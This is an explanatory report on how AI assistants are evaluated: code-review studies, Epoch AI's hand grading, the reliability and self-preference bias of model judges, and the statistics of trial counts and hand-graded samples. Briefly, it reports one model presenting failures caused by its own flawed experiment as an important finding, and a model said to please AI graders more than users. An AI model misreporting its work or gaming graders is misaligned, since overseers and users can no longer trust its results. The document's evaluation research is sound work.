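Faults outside the core function were about as common in the changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. If the tests measured overall quality, the passing changes should also have had better documentation and cleaner formatting, so the two grades seem to have measured different qualities. However, only four changes passed, so a single change shifts any percentage for that group by 25 points. One of the four had a functional fault that the tests missed, so the check was also somewhat narrow.

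The result of zero sounds worse than it is, because a single fault was enough to make a change unready. For the four changes that had passed the tests, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the remaining problems, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. These estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, but a company that wants to know how much time an agent saves would still learn more from them than from a count of changes ready to merge.

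The reviewers in the 2025 study may have been too strict. They were not maintainers of the projects, they knew that an agent had written the code, and they did not grade the human solutions in the same way. To deal with these weaknesses, the 2026 study used maintainers as reviewers, hid who had written the code, and included human solutions as a baseline. The two studies' results are not directly comparable, because the lack of adequate new tests would have been enough to reject all four of the changes that passed in 2025, while the maintainers in 2026 disregarded missing tests. But disregarding them would not have made any of the 15 earlier changes acceptable, because each had at least three of the five faults.

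### Epoch AI's hand-graded work

The research group Epoch AI made a broader comparison using its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on these tasks, and none met the group's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when graded by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more under the same grading. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

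The November test followed a similar round in October with slightly older models. In that round, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each did 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

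A task's score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfies. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean two thirds of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but capped their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The work could still earn rubric points for running the experiment and writing up the results, even though a researcher could not use its conclusion.

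The scores may also understate how much of the office's work the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers keep dropping tasks that models can already do well, the average score will stay low even as the models do more of the job.

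#### What the 17 points could mean

The maintainers and the tests graded the same code, but Epoch AI's index and its hand grades come from different tasks. The 17-point difference could therefore arise because the two models are good at different things, even if every grader was accurate. An overall tie can hide such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier versions nearly equal overall scores, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, a strength that would help little in designing a chart, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

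The two measures also diverged in October, but the other way round: after an update to the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but people rated their work about the same. A small lead on the index is evidently a poor predictor of which model will do better at this office.

Narrow checks could explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but bad at working out what the user wanted. A model like that would do better on benchmarks than at office work. But this is one person's impression, and it doesn't show how much of the 17 points comes from weak benchmarks.

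Chance could also contribute to the difference. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's 11, scoring 62 points higher on each of three tasks would account for Fable 5.2's entire lead. A second set of graders and repeated attempts would show how stable the difference is.

A human baseline would help answer the separate question of how far the models are from an employee's standard. Epoch AI defines 100 per cent as work good enough to hand over to a model. The maintainers' 68 per cent shows that real people's work may not always meet a strict reviewer's standard. If Epoch AI's own staff averaged 90 per cent when graded blind by the same rubric, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 65 would be 72 per cent of the human level. The difference between the two models would hardly change, rising from 17 points to about 19, because the adjustment divides both scores by the same number.

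The main evidence that the hand grades measure something different from benchmarks is where the models failed. In October they did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to infer a style from examples or decide which results mattered. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and had many examples to follow, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. A staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but models still struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

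Epoch AI could test this more directly by also grading the same work with programs that check, for example, whether each number in a chart matches the source data and whether an interactive tool runs without errors. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 passed these checks equally often but still differed by 17 points in the hand grades, unequal skill at the measurable parts of the tasks would be much less likely to explain the gap.

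## Can a language model stand in for the raters?

Few developers can afford to have staff read every piece of work from every new version of an assistant, as Epoch AI's staff did, so many use a model judge, which costs far less. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid about $78 for two models to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

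A judge works only from its prompt. The developer writes an instruction, a rubric and a format for the verdict, and a program adds the user's request and the reply. The judge then writes its verdict, often after a short explanation, and the program extracts the score. If the prompt leaves out the calendar entry, the judge will probably give the 13:30 booking full marks, as the human rater did.

### One statement or the whole reply

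The full meeting check passed an assistant that booked the meeting with Priya correctly and then replied "Sorry, I couldn't book 3:30 pm". A developer can catch this error by asking a judge whether a statement such as "The reply tells the user that the meeting is booked for 3:30 pm" is true.

A language model judging replies works much like a pass-or-fail check when it is given a narrow question with a definite answer. Two competent people would nearly always agree on the answer, and anyone who doubts a verdict can check it by reading the reply. The answer to "How good is this reply, from 1 to 5?" depends on which qualities the model counts and how heavily it weights them, so nobody can easily show that a 3 should have been a 4.

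Judges still get narrow questions wrong. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned the instructions in IFEval, such as a ban on commas, into yes-or-no questions for 12 judges. The judges agreed with IFEval's programs 81 to 91 per cent of the time. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, since models obey most of these instructions and a judge that passed everything would also have scored well. Developers should use a program to check any instruction that a program can check.

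### The same prompt, a different verdict

A language model judge can give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The figure was about 5 per cent or less on half of the pairs, but above 20 per cent on 28 per cent of them.

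Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so a judge should change its verdict less often when one answer is clearly better. The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, so some of the reversals may come from a preference for one position. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

Setting a judge model's temperature to 0 makes its scores more consistent but doesn't remove all the variation. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had newer models grade the same Thai bar-exam essays three times at that setting. Claude's scores were almost identical each time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.998, while GPT-5.4 Pro's varied more, with an alpha of 0.877. Even a perfectly consistent judge can be wrong every time, for example because it lacks information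 it needs to grade the answer.

### How closely judges match experts

OpenAI trained an automated grader based on GPT-5 to compare deliverables as an expert would in GDPval, its test of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time.

The five-point gap between the judge and an expert is larger than it looks, because ties earn half credit. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 per cent, and the judge's margin above that baseline is at most three quarters of an expert's.

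OpenAI's grader agreed with experts less than its average when it assessed work by OpenAI's own more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts also agreed less with one another about strong models' work, so the lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on work by other companies' models. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper proxy but still recommends human experts.

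#### RAND's five methods

How a developer presents the rubric also affects accuracy. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods on tasks that experts had already scored:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric and gives a score in one step.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
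- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no on each item of an existing list, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores as judge and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. A lower percentage means closer agreement.

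| Method | Student essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Ordering DNA online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric did best overall. On essays and biology answers, several methods performed within the margin of error of one another, but the elaborate ones sometimes failed badly. Prompt optimisation was especially erratic, with an error on harmful requests of 47 per cent with GPT-4.1 but 12 to 15 per cent with the other four models.

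Two of these methods split the grading into narrow questions, but their results don't necessarily count against such questions. Each verdict can be accurate and the total still wrong if the list omits something or gives it the wrong weight. In criteria decomposition, a model wrote the criteria and the weights came from artificial examples, so such errors could easily have occurred. The expert-written list of items did help smaller models with biology. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26 to 16 per cent, perhaps because a weak model misses parts of a long rubric.

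Dev and colleagues also compared the GPT-4.1 judge with non-expert graders. The judge's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. They estimate that the judge cost less than a thousandth as much, and recommend using model judges to replace or supplement non-expert graders. The comparison used three people for each task, and the judges are now old models, so newer ones may well do better.

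### The alternative annotator test

An agreement rate of 66 per cent doesn't tell a developer whether to dismiss the raters. People disagree with one another too, so the useful comparison is between the judge and one more person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
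2. The developer sets one person's labels aside. For each item, a program measures how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the absent person does.
3. The program computes *ρ*<sub>judge</sub>, the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the absent person, and *ρ*<sub>person</sub>, the share on which the absent person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
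4. A significance test asks whether *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> > *ρ*<sub>person</sub> − *ε*. The margin *ε* favours the judge because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 if the people are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge may replace the people if it wins against at least half of them.

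Suppose three executive assistants and a judge label 100 of the scheduling assistant's replies as acceptable or not. The developer compares how well the judge's labels and the first person's labels match those of the other two people. The judge matches better on 14 replies, the first person matches better on 16, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> is 0.84 and *ρ*<sub>person</sub> is 0.86. The judge's score is 0.02 lower, with a standard error of about 0.055 on the difference.

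With the 0.2 margin for experts, the judge is 3.3 standard errors past the threshold and wins. With the 0.1 margin for crowd workers, it is only 1.5 standard errors past the threshold and doesn't win, since it needs about 1.7 even before the correction. The result therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer would trade for a lower cost. A judge can pass against experts even if it is somewhat worse than they are.

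Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten sets of human labels. With a basic prompt, none of the six passed on MT-Bench, the task most like ordinary model evaluation, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A developer should therefore test the judge separately on each question it will answer.

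The original test needs the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the data support the conclusion that the replacement raises disagreement, 1 − α, by less than 10 per cent. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must stay above 0.56.

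Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt asked them to reason first. That rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt out of up to five, though choosing the best prompt afterwards makes a judge look somewhat better than it is. The test worked well on one dataset that had known right answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

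The test is less useful for ratings of which output people prefer. In most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues used, alpha among the human raters was below 0.2. When people agree so little, replacing one of them with a model hardly changes the agreement, so a pass is weak evidence that the model can stand in for a rater. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

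Both tests also use the human labels as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. Suppose Priya is in London and all three raters miss that the assistant booked her for 8:30 pm her time. A judge that flags the error will score lower than each of them on that item.

### When the rubric doesn't pick a winner

Suppose a rubric has four criteria: the reply names the guest, gives the time, sounds friendly and has fewer than 15 words. One reply meets only the first two criteria and another meets only the last two. If the first two are worth 0.3 each and the others 0.2 each, the first reply wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Swapping the weights reverses the result, so the criteria alone don't determine which reply wins.

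Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, built a test called TradeoffBench to see what judges do when a rubric doesn't settle which answer is better. Each pair of answers has five criteria, and an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge has to reply "UNDERDETERMINED". The prompt forbids the judge to invent weights for the criteria or count which answer wins on more of them. In the main experiment the judges didn't have to read the answers, because the prompt stated which was better on each criterion.

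Six models without a reasoning mode, or with it switched off, still named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts. They made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs in which one answer clearly won or the two were equal. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and it always chose the one that won on more criteria, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden.

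Switching on reasoning mode almost eliminated the problem. Three models using it named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts. But a judge can follow a rule only if the developer supplies one. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, read the actual answers and, when given the rule, did not name a winner in any of 400 judgements of conflicts. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 judgements, and in 119 of those it did not mention the assumption behind its choice. The required output format also changed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

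If a rubric doesn't say how to weigh its criteria, a language model asked to pick the better reply may choose the weights itself without saying so. A human rater would do the same, so this isn't exactly a mistake, but the developer may think the verdict follows from the rubric alone. The developer can avoid this by stating the weights or by asking the model to score each criterion separately.

But separate scores don't guarantee agreement with people. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 human comparisons in which each rater gave an overall preference and separate preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Applying the strict rule to a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's overall preference only 0.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 28.8 per cent when they applied the rule to the average of three other people's scores. Most of the disagreement evidently came from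 differences in how people scored the criteria. A judge that follows the rule perfectly but scores truthfulness differently from a user will often pick a different winner.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Developers often use a judge from the same company as the model under test. To measure whether this inflates scores, Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, according to a program, and calculated

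ratio = (how often the judge wrongly passes its own failures) / (how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures).

A ratio above 1 means that the judge is more lenient with its own output. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On a programming benchmark that used hidden tests as the criteria, the difference was statistically clear for eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78 per cent more likely to pass its own failing code than failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely, although 97 per cent of its verdicts overall were right.

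A capable model's failures tend to contain mistakes that it didn't notice while writing, and it may overlook the same mistakes while grading. This could explain GPT-5's ratio even if the model doesn't recognise and favour its own code. The score is too high under either explanation, and a better rubric won't fix that.

Yang and colleagues tested for favouritism more directly. They paired answers that two other models had scored as about equally good, and counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own answers, choosing them 19 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42 per cent. A model that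 overrates its own code can therefore still underrate its own prose.

The evidence is also mixed on whether models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight model judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and they similarly favoured other models from the same family. But *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five leading models how well research ideas would work in practice, and found that they were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models'.

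A developer has good reason to choose a judge from a different family than the model being evaluated, even though a judge may not be biased in its own favour. A majority vote among judges from several families also helps. It reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' experiments but did not remove it.

### A cheap substitute or a copy of the raters' faults?

Supporters of model judges can point to the thousandfold saving and to judges that agree with experts as well as another person would. Critics can reply that calibrating a judge against people also passes on their mistakes, and that the judge has faults of its own. Some evidence suggests that judges exaggerate human biases as well as copying them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared 12 judges with human labels, and on most measures most of the judges favoured longer replies more than people did.

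Which side is right depends largely on the question the judge is given. When a judge decides whether a reply gives the time of the meeting, people seldom make mistakes that it could copy, and a developer can check a sample of its verdicts in minutes. A judge that passes the alternative annotator test on this question is a reasonable substitute for human raters. When a judge decides which of two replies users would prefer, it imitates raters who often disagree and who may reward length or flattery. High agreement with them is then weaker evidence that it judges well, and could hide the same problem that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o.

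Calibration also applies only to the kind of replies used for it. GDPval's grader was less reliable on the strongest OpenAI models, which are the ones OpenAI most needs to grade reliably. If the developer of the scheduling assistant switches to a new model, the old agreement figures may no longer hold, and people should grade a fresh sample of the new model's replies before the judge is used again.

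## How many trials or ratings does each method need?

The right size for a fresh sample depends on what the developer wants to learn from it, and so does the right number of trials for a program to check. One trial is too few for almost any purpose. An assistant that gets the booking wrong four times in ten will pass a single trial 60 per cent of the time, so one pass hardly distinguishes it from an assistant that never fails.

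### Passes without a failure

A long run of passes is much better evidence than a short one. If the assistant fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 straight passes is 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049. An assistant that fails more often would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time, so after 300 passes the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

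When every trial passes, the usual shortcut for the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of trials. This works well from about 30 trials upwards. The limit is about 10 per cent after 30 passes, and the exact figure after ten passes is 26 per cent. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

This calculation assumes that trials are independent, but related test cases often aren't. In *VeRA* (2026), which generates new variants of competition mathematics questions, experts audited 209 variants and found no errors. That puts the error rate below 1.4 per cent if every variant counts separately. But variants in the same family share a program that computes the answer, so one bug could cause errors in several of them. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0 per cent.

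The limit also applies only to the kind of request tested. If the developer runs "Book Priya for Thursday at 3:30 pm" 300 times on the same calendar, the result is not evidence about recurring meetings or guests in London. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability claims should specify the users and the conditions of use. Zhao also distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. A test set full of double bookings and people called John is good for finding faults, but its pass rate will probably be lower than the rate ordinary users experience. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, the developer should draw requests at random from real use.

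### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures describe how a model does over several attempts at the same task. As Anthropic defines them, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>  and  pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

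| Success rate per trial | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98% | 42% | 10% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 86% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% | 92% |

The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is a suitable measure for a tool that drafts several invitations for the user to choose from. The chance that every attempt succeeds is more relevant for an assistant that books meetings unsupervised, because a user with eight meetings to book wants all eight to be right. If each booking has a 95 per cent chance of being right, about one such user in three will find at least one mistake.

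A developer with several test cases has to calculate pass^*k* for each case and then average the results. Suppose an assistant always succeeds on 19 kinds of request and always fails on the twentieth. Its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 95 per cent. An assistant that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on every kind of request has the same average but a pass^8 of 66 per cent. A developer who runs each case only once can't distinguish the two assistants.

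*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. Its 544 questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people. They form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. To get credit for a family, a model has to give 16 correct answers, four to each question, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure.

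The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70 per cent of families (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It did so in 92.4 per cent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. A developer can therefore look for the kinds of request that fail and perhaps fix them.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the 92.4 per cent figure doesn't estimate how consistent the model is on everyday questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on these questions in a single attempt.

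The researchers estimated the scores' margin of error by recalculating them 10,000 times, each time using whole families drawn at random from the 136, with repeats allowed (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Drawing single questions would have made the scores look more precise than they are, for the same reason that *VeRA* counts families.

### Telling two versions apart

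Comparing two versions of an assistant often takes more trials than testing one, and the number depends mostly on how far apart their pass rates are. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which take fewer trials to detect. A test of two pass rates is usually designed to have a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With those settings, detecting an improvement from 40 to 80 per cent takes about 20 independent trials of each version, while detecting one from 90 to 93 per cent takes about 1,350.

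### Correcting for an imperfect check

More trials don't help with a check's own mistakes. Suppose the assistant truly succeeds in 90 per cent of trials, and the check fails 5 per cent of good bookings and passes 20 per cent of bad ones. The observed pass rate is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875,

and with more trials the score only settles closer to 87.5 per cent. An assistant with a true success rate of 50 per cent would score 57.5 per cent on the same check. The check therefore lowers the score of the strong assistant, raises that of the weak one, and shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 30.

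If the developer knows the two error rates, a formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate) = (0.875 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.90

Rogan and Gladen published a method in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, which also produce false positives and false negatives.

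The error rates come from a sample that people grade by hand. Suppose an office manager grades 200 trials, chosen at random, without seeing the check's verdicts:

| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Manager rejects | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The false-fail rate is 9 out of 180 good bookings, or 5 per cent, and the false-pass rate is 4 out of 20 bad ones, or 20 per cent. This calculation needs a random sample. Suppose the developer wants to study more of the rare fails and has the manager grade 100 passes and 100 fails. About 36 of the fails and 98 of the passes would be good bookings, which would suggest a false-fail rate of 27 per cent. The developer can use such a sample only after weighting the passes and fails by how common they are among all the trials.

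#### How many trials to grade by hand

Lee and colleagues also give a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the two error rates. With the manager's 200 trials, and assuming the program has checked many thousands more, the estimated true rate is 90 per cent, plus or minus about 4.5 points. The manager's verdicts alone give 90 per cent, plus or minus 4.2 points, so with a check this poor, the developer would do slightly better to ignore it and report the manager's figure.

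The correction is worthwhile when the check is more accurate. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested an automatic verifier against human judgements on 200 cases, split about evenly between valid and invalid work. The verifier wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two, so both error rates were 2 per cent. If the meeting check were that accurate, the margin from the same 200 hand-graded trials would fall to about 2 points. Without the check, the manager would have to grade about 850 trials to get the same margin.

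A method called PPI++ makes more efficient use of a poor check than the formula does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the two. PPI++ starts from the human pass rate in the sample and adjusts it if the sample seems unusually easy or hard. For example, if the check passed 89 per cent of the hand-graded trials but only 87.5 per cent of all trials, the sample was probably a little easy, so PPI++ would lower the manager's 90 per cent to about 89. With the manager's sample and the original check, its margin would be about 3 points, smaller than the margin from either the formula or the manager's grades alone.

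The formula's one advantage over PPI++ is that the developer can reuse the error rates for a new version without grading more trials. This is safe only if the check makes errors at the same rates on both versions. Suppose the new version also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but words its confirmations in ways that raise the check's false-fail rate to 15 per cent. The check would pass 78.5 per cent of its trials, and correcting this with the old error rates would give 78 per cent. The new version would look 12 points worse than the old one, although both succeed equally often.

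Fiedler found a failure of this kind with real models. Two judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions in mathematics and biology. In biology, the formula's denominator was 0.09 for one judge grading Gemma's answers and 0.38 for the same judge grading Qwen's. At 0.09, the judge was barely better than guessing, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 11 points after correction. Using the same error rates for both models could even reverse the comparison, giving the worse model a confident lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model before relying on a corrected score. This requires hand-graded answers from each model, which removes much of the expected saving.

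All of this assumes that the manager's verdicts are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) extends the formula to human graders who make mistakes. If the manager rejects 2 per cent of good bookings and accepts 30 per cent of bad ones, a true rate of 90 per cent appears as 91.2 per cent. The same formula can correct for these errors, but someone must first measure them, for instance by carefully checking a few dozen bookings against every calendar and time zone.

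### How many comparisons?

Human preferences are usually less lopsided than pass rates, so it takes many votes to detect them. Suppose people would choose the new version's reply 55 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. To distinguish this from an even split, with the same 5 per cent risk and 80 per cent chance as before, the developer needs

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))<sup>2</sup> / (0.55 − 0.50)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 783

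untied comparisons. If a fifth of all comparisons end in ties, that means collecting about 980.

| True preference for the new version | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. The scheduling developer's earlier result of 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties is weak evidence that one version is better, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

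The figure of 783 is for independent votes, but votes on the same pair of replies tend to agree. If the new version left the time out of one invitation, five raters who see that pair will probably all vote against it, and the developer learns about only one bad invitation from five votes. Votes by the same person are also correlated, because somebody who likes short messages will keep choosing the shorter one.

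Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of votes each person gives and *r* is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With a correlation of only 0.05, the developer needs about 1,140 votes if each person gives ten, and about 4,660 if each person gives 100. It's therefore much better to recruit more people than to ask the same few for more votes.

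Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show the effect of ignoring who gave each rating in an analysis. They simulated two models meant to reproduce human ratings. Both drew their answers from real ratings, but the researchers altered 30 per cent of the second model's answers at random, so a sound test should find the first model better.

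In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. When the simulation kept each person's ratings together, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) of 0.045. The p-value fell to 0.019 when the simulation treated each conversation's ratings as if they came from unrelated people. The effect was larger for social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, where taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on one measure of accuracy.

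### More items or more raters?

A developer who can afford 600 ratings could collect one on each of 600 replies or three on each of 200. Researchers disagree about which is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed budget can be better spent on fewer items, with as many as 100 ratings each.

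The first result follows from simple arithmetic if the aim is to estimate an average score. Let *a* be the variance between replies, because some are better than others, and *b* the variance between different people's ratings of the same reply. If *N* replies get *K* ratings each, the variance of the average is

*a*/*N* + *b*/(*NK*) = (*Ka* + *b*) / (*NK*).

For a fixed total number of ratings, *NK*, the variance is smallest with one rating per reply (*K* = 1). A second rating of the same reply reduces only the variance from disagreement between raters, while a rating of a new reply reduces both sources of variance.

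Most studies that favour more raters measure how closely a model's answers match those of a whole group of people. One rating can't show whether everyone finds a joke in an invitation harmless or half of them find it rude, so testing whether a model can predict this takes many ratings of each joke. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, measures that used the full spread of opinion often needed only 1,000 ratings in total, but worked best with 40 to 100 per item. For measures based on the most common answer, the best number per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the data. In general, they suggest considering more raters per item than the usual three to five.

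For the scheduling assistant, this suggests that a developer choosing between two versions should collect one vote on each of many requests, from many people, except on the small shared subset needed to measure agreement. To test whether a model judge can predict which messages users find rude, it would be better to use fewer messages and far more raters.

### Cost and time

Once somebody has written a check, most of the cost of 300 trials is likely to come from running the assistant itself.

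Expert ratings can take far more time. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues needed 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour, which adds up to about a year of full-time work for one person. Simpler comparisons are much faster. Graduate students spent three to five minutes on each Arena comparison, and at that rate 783 comparisons would take 39 to 65 hours.

Scoring both replies in 783 pairs would cost about $60 with a model judge and $3,900 to $5,900 with people, at the prices Yang and colleagues gave. A developer could easily afford to have the judge score 10,000 pairs, but all the verdicts would come from a single rater, so they would show only which version that judge prefers.

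## How can checks and ratings be combined for one system?

Programs and model judges can grade thousands of bookings, but people can read only a small share of them. The developer of the scheduling assistant must therefore decide which grader handles each requirement and which trials a person should read. For each trial in the plan below, the developer records the request, every message, and the calendar before and after.

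| Requirement | Grader | What sends a case to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right time | A program compares the new entry's start with the requested time, in the right time zone | The request is vague and the booking is borderline, such as 16:30 for "not too late" |
| No other entry changed | A program compares the calendar before and after | The assistant made an unlisted change that the user might have expected, such as moving a reminder |
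| Message matches calendar | A model judge answers whether the reply gives the time that is in the calendar | The judge answers "unknown", or a program finds a different time in the reply |
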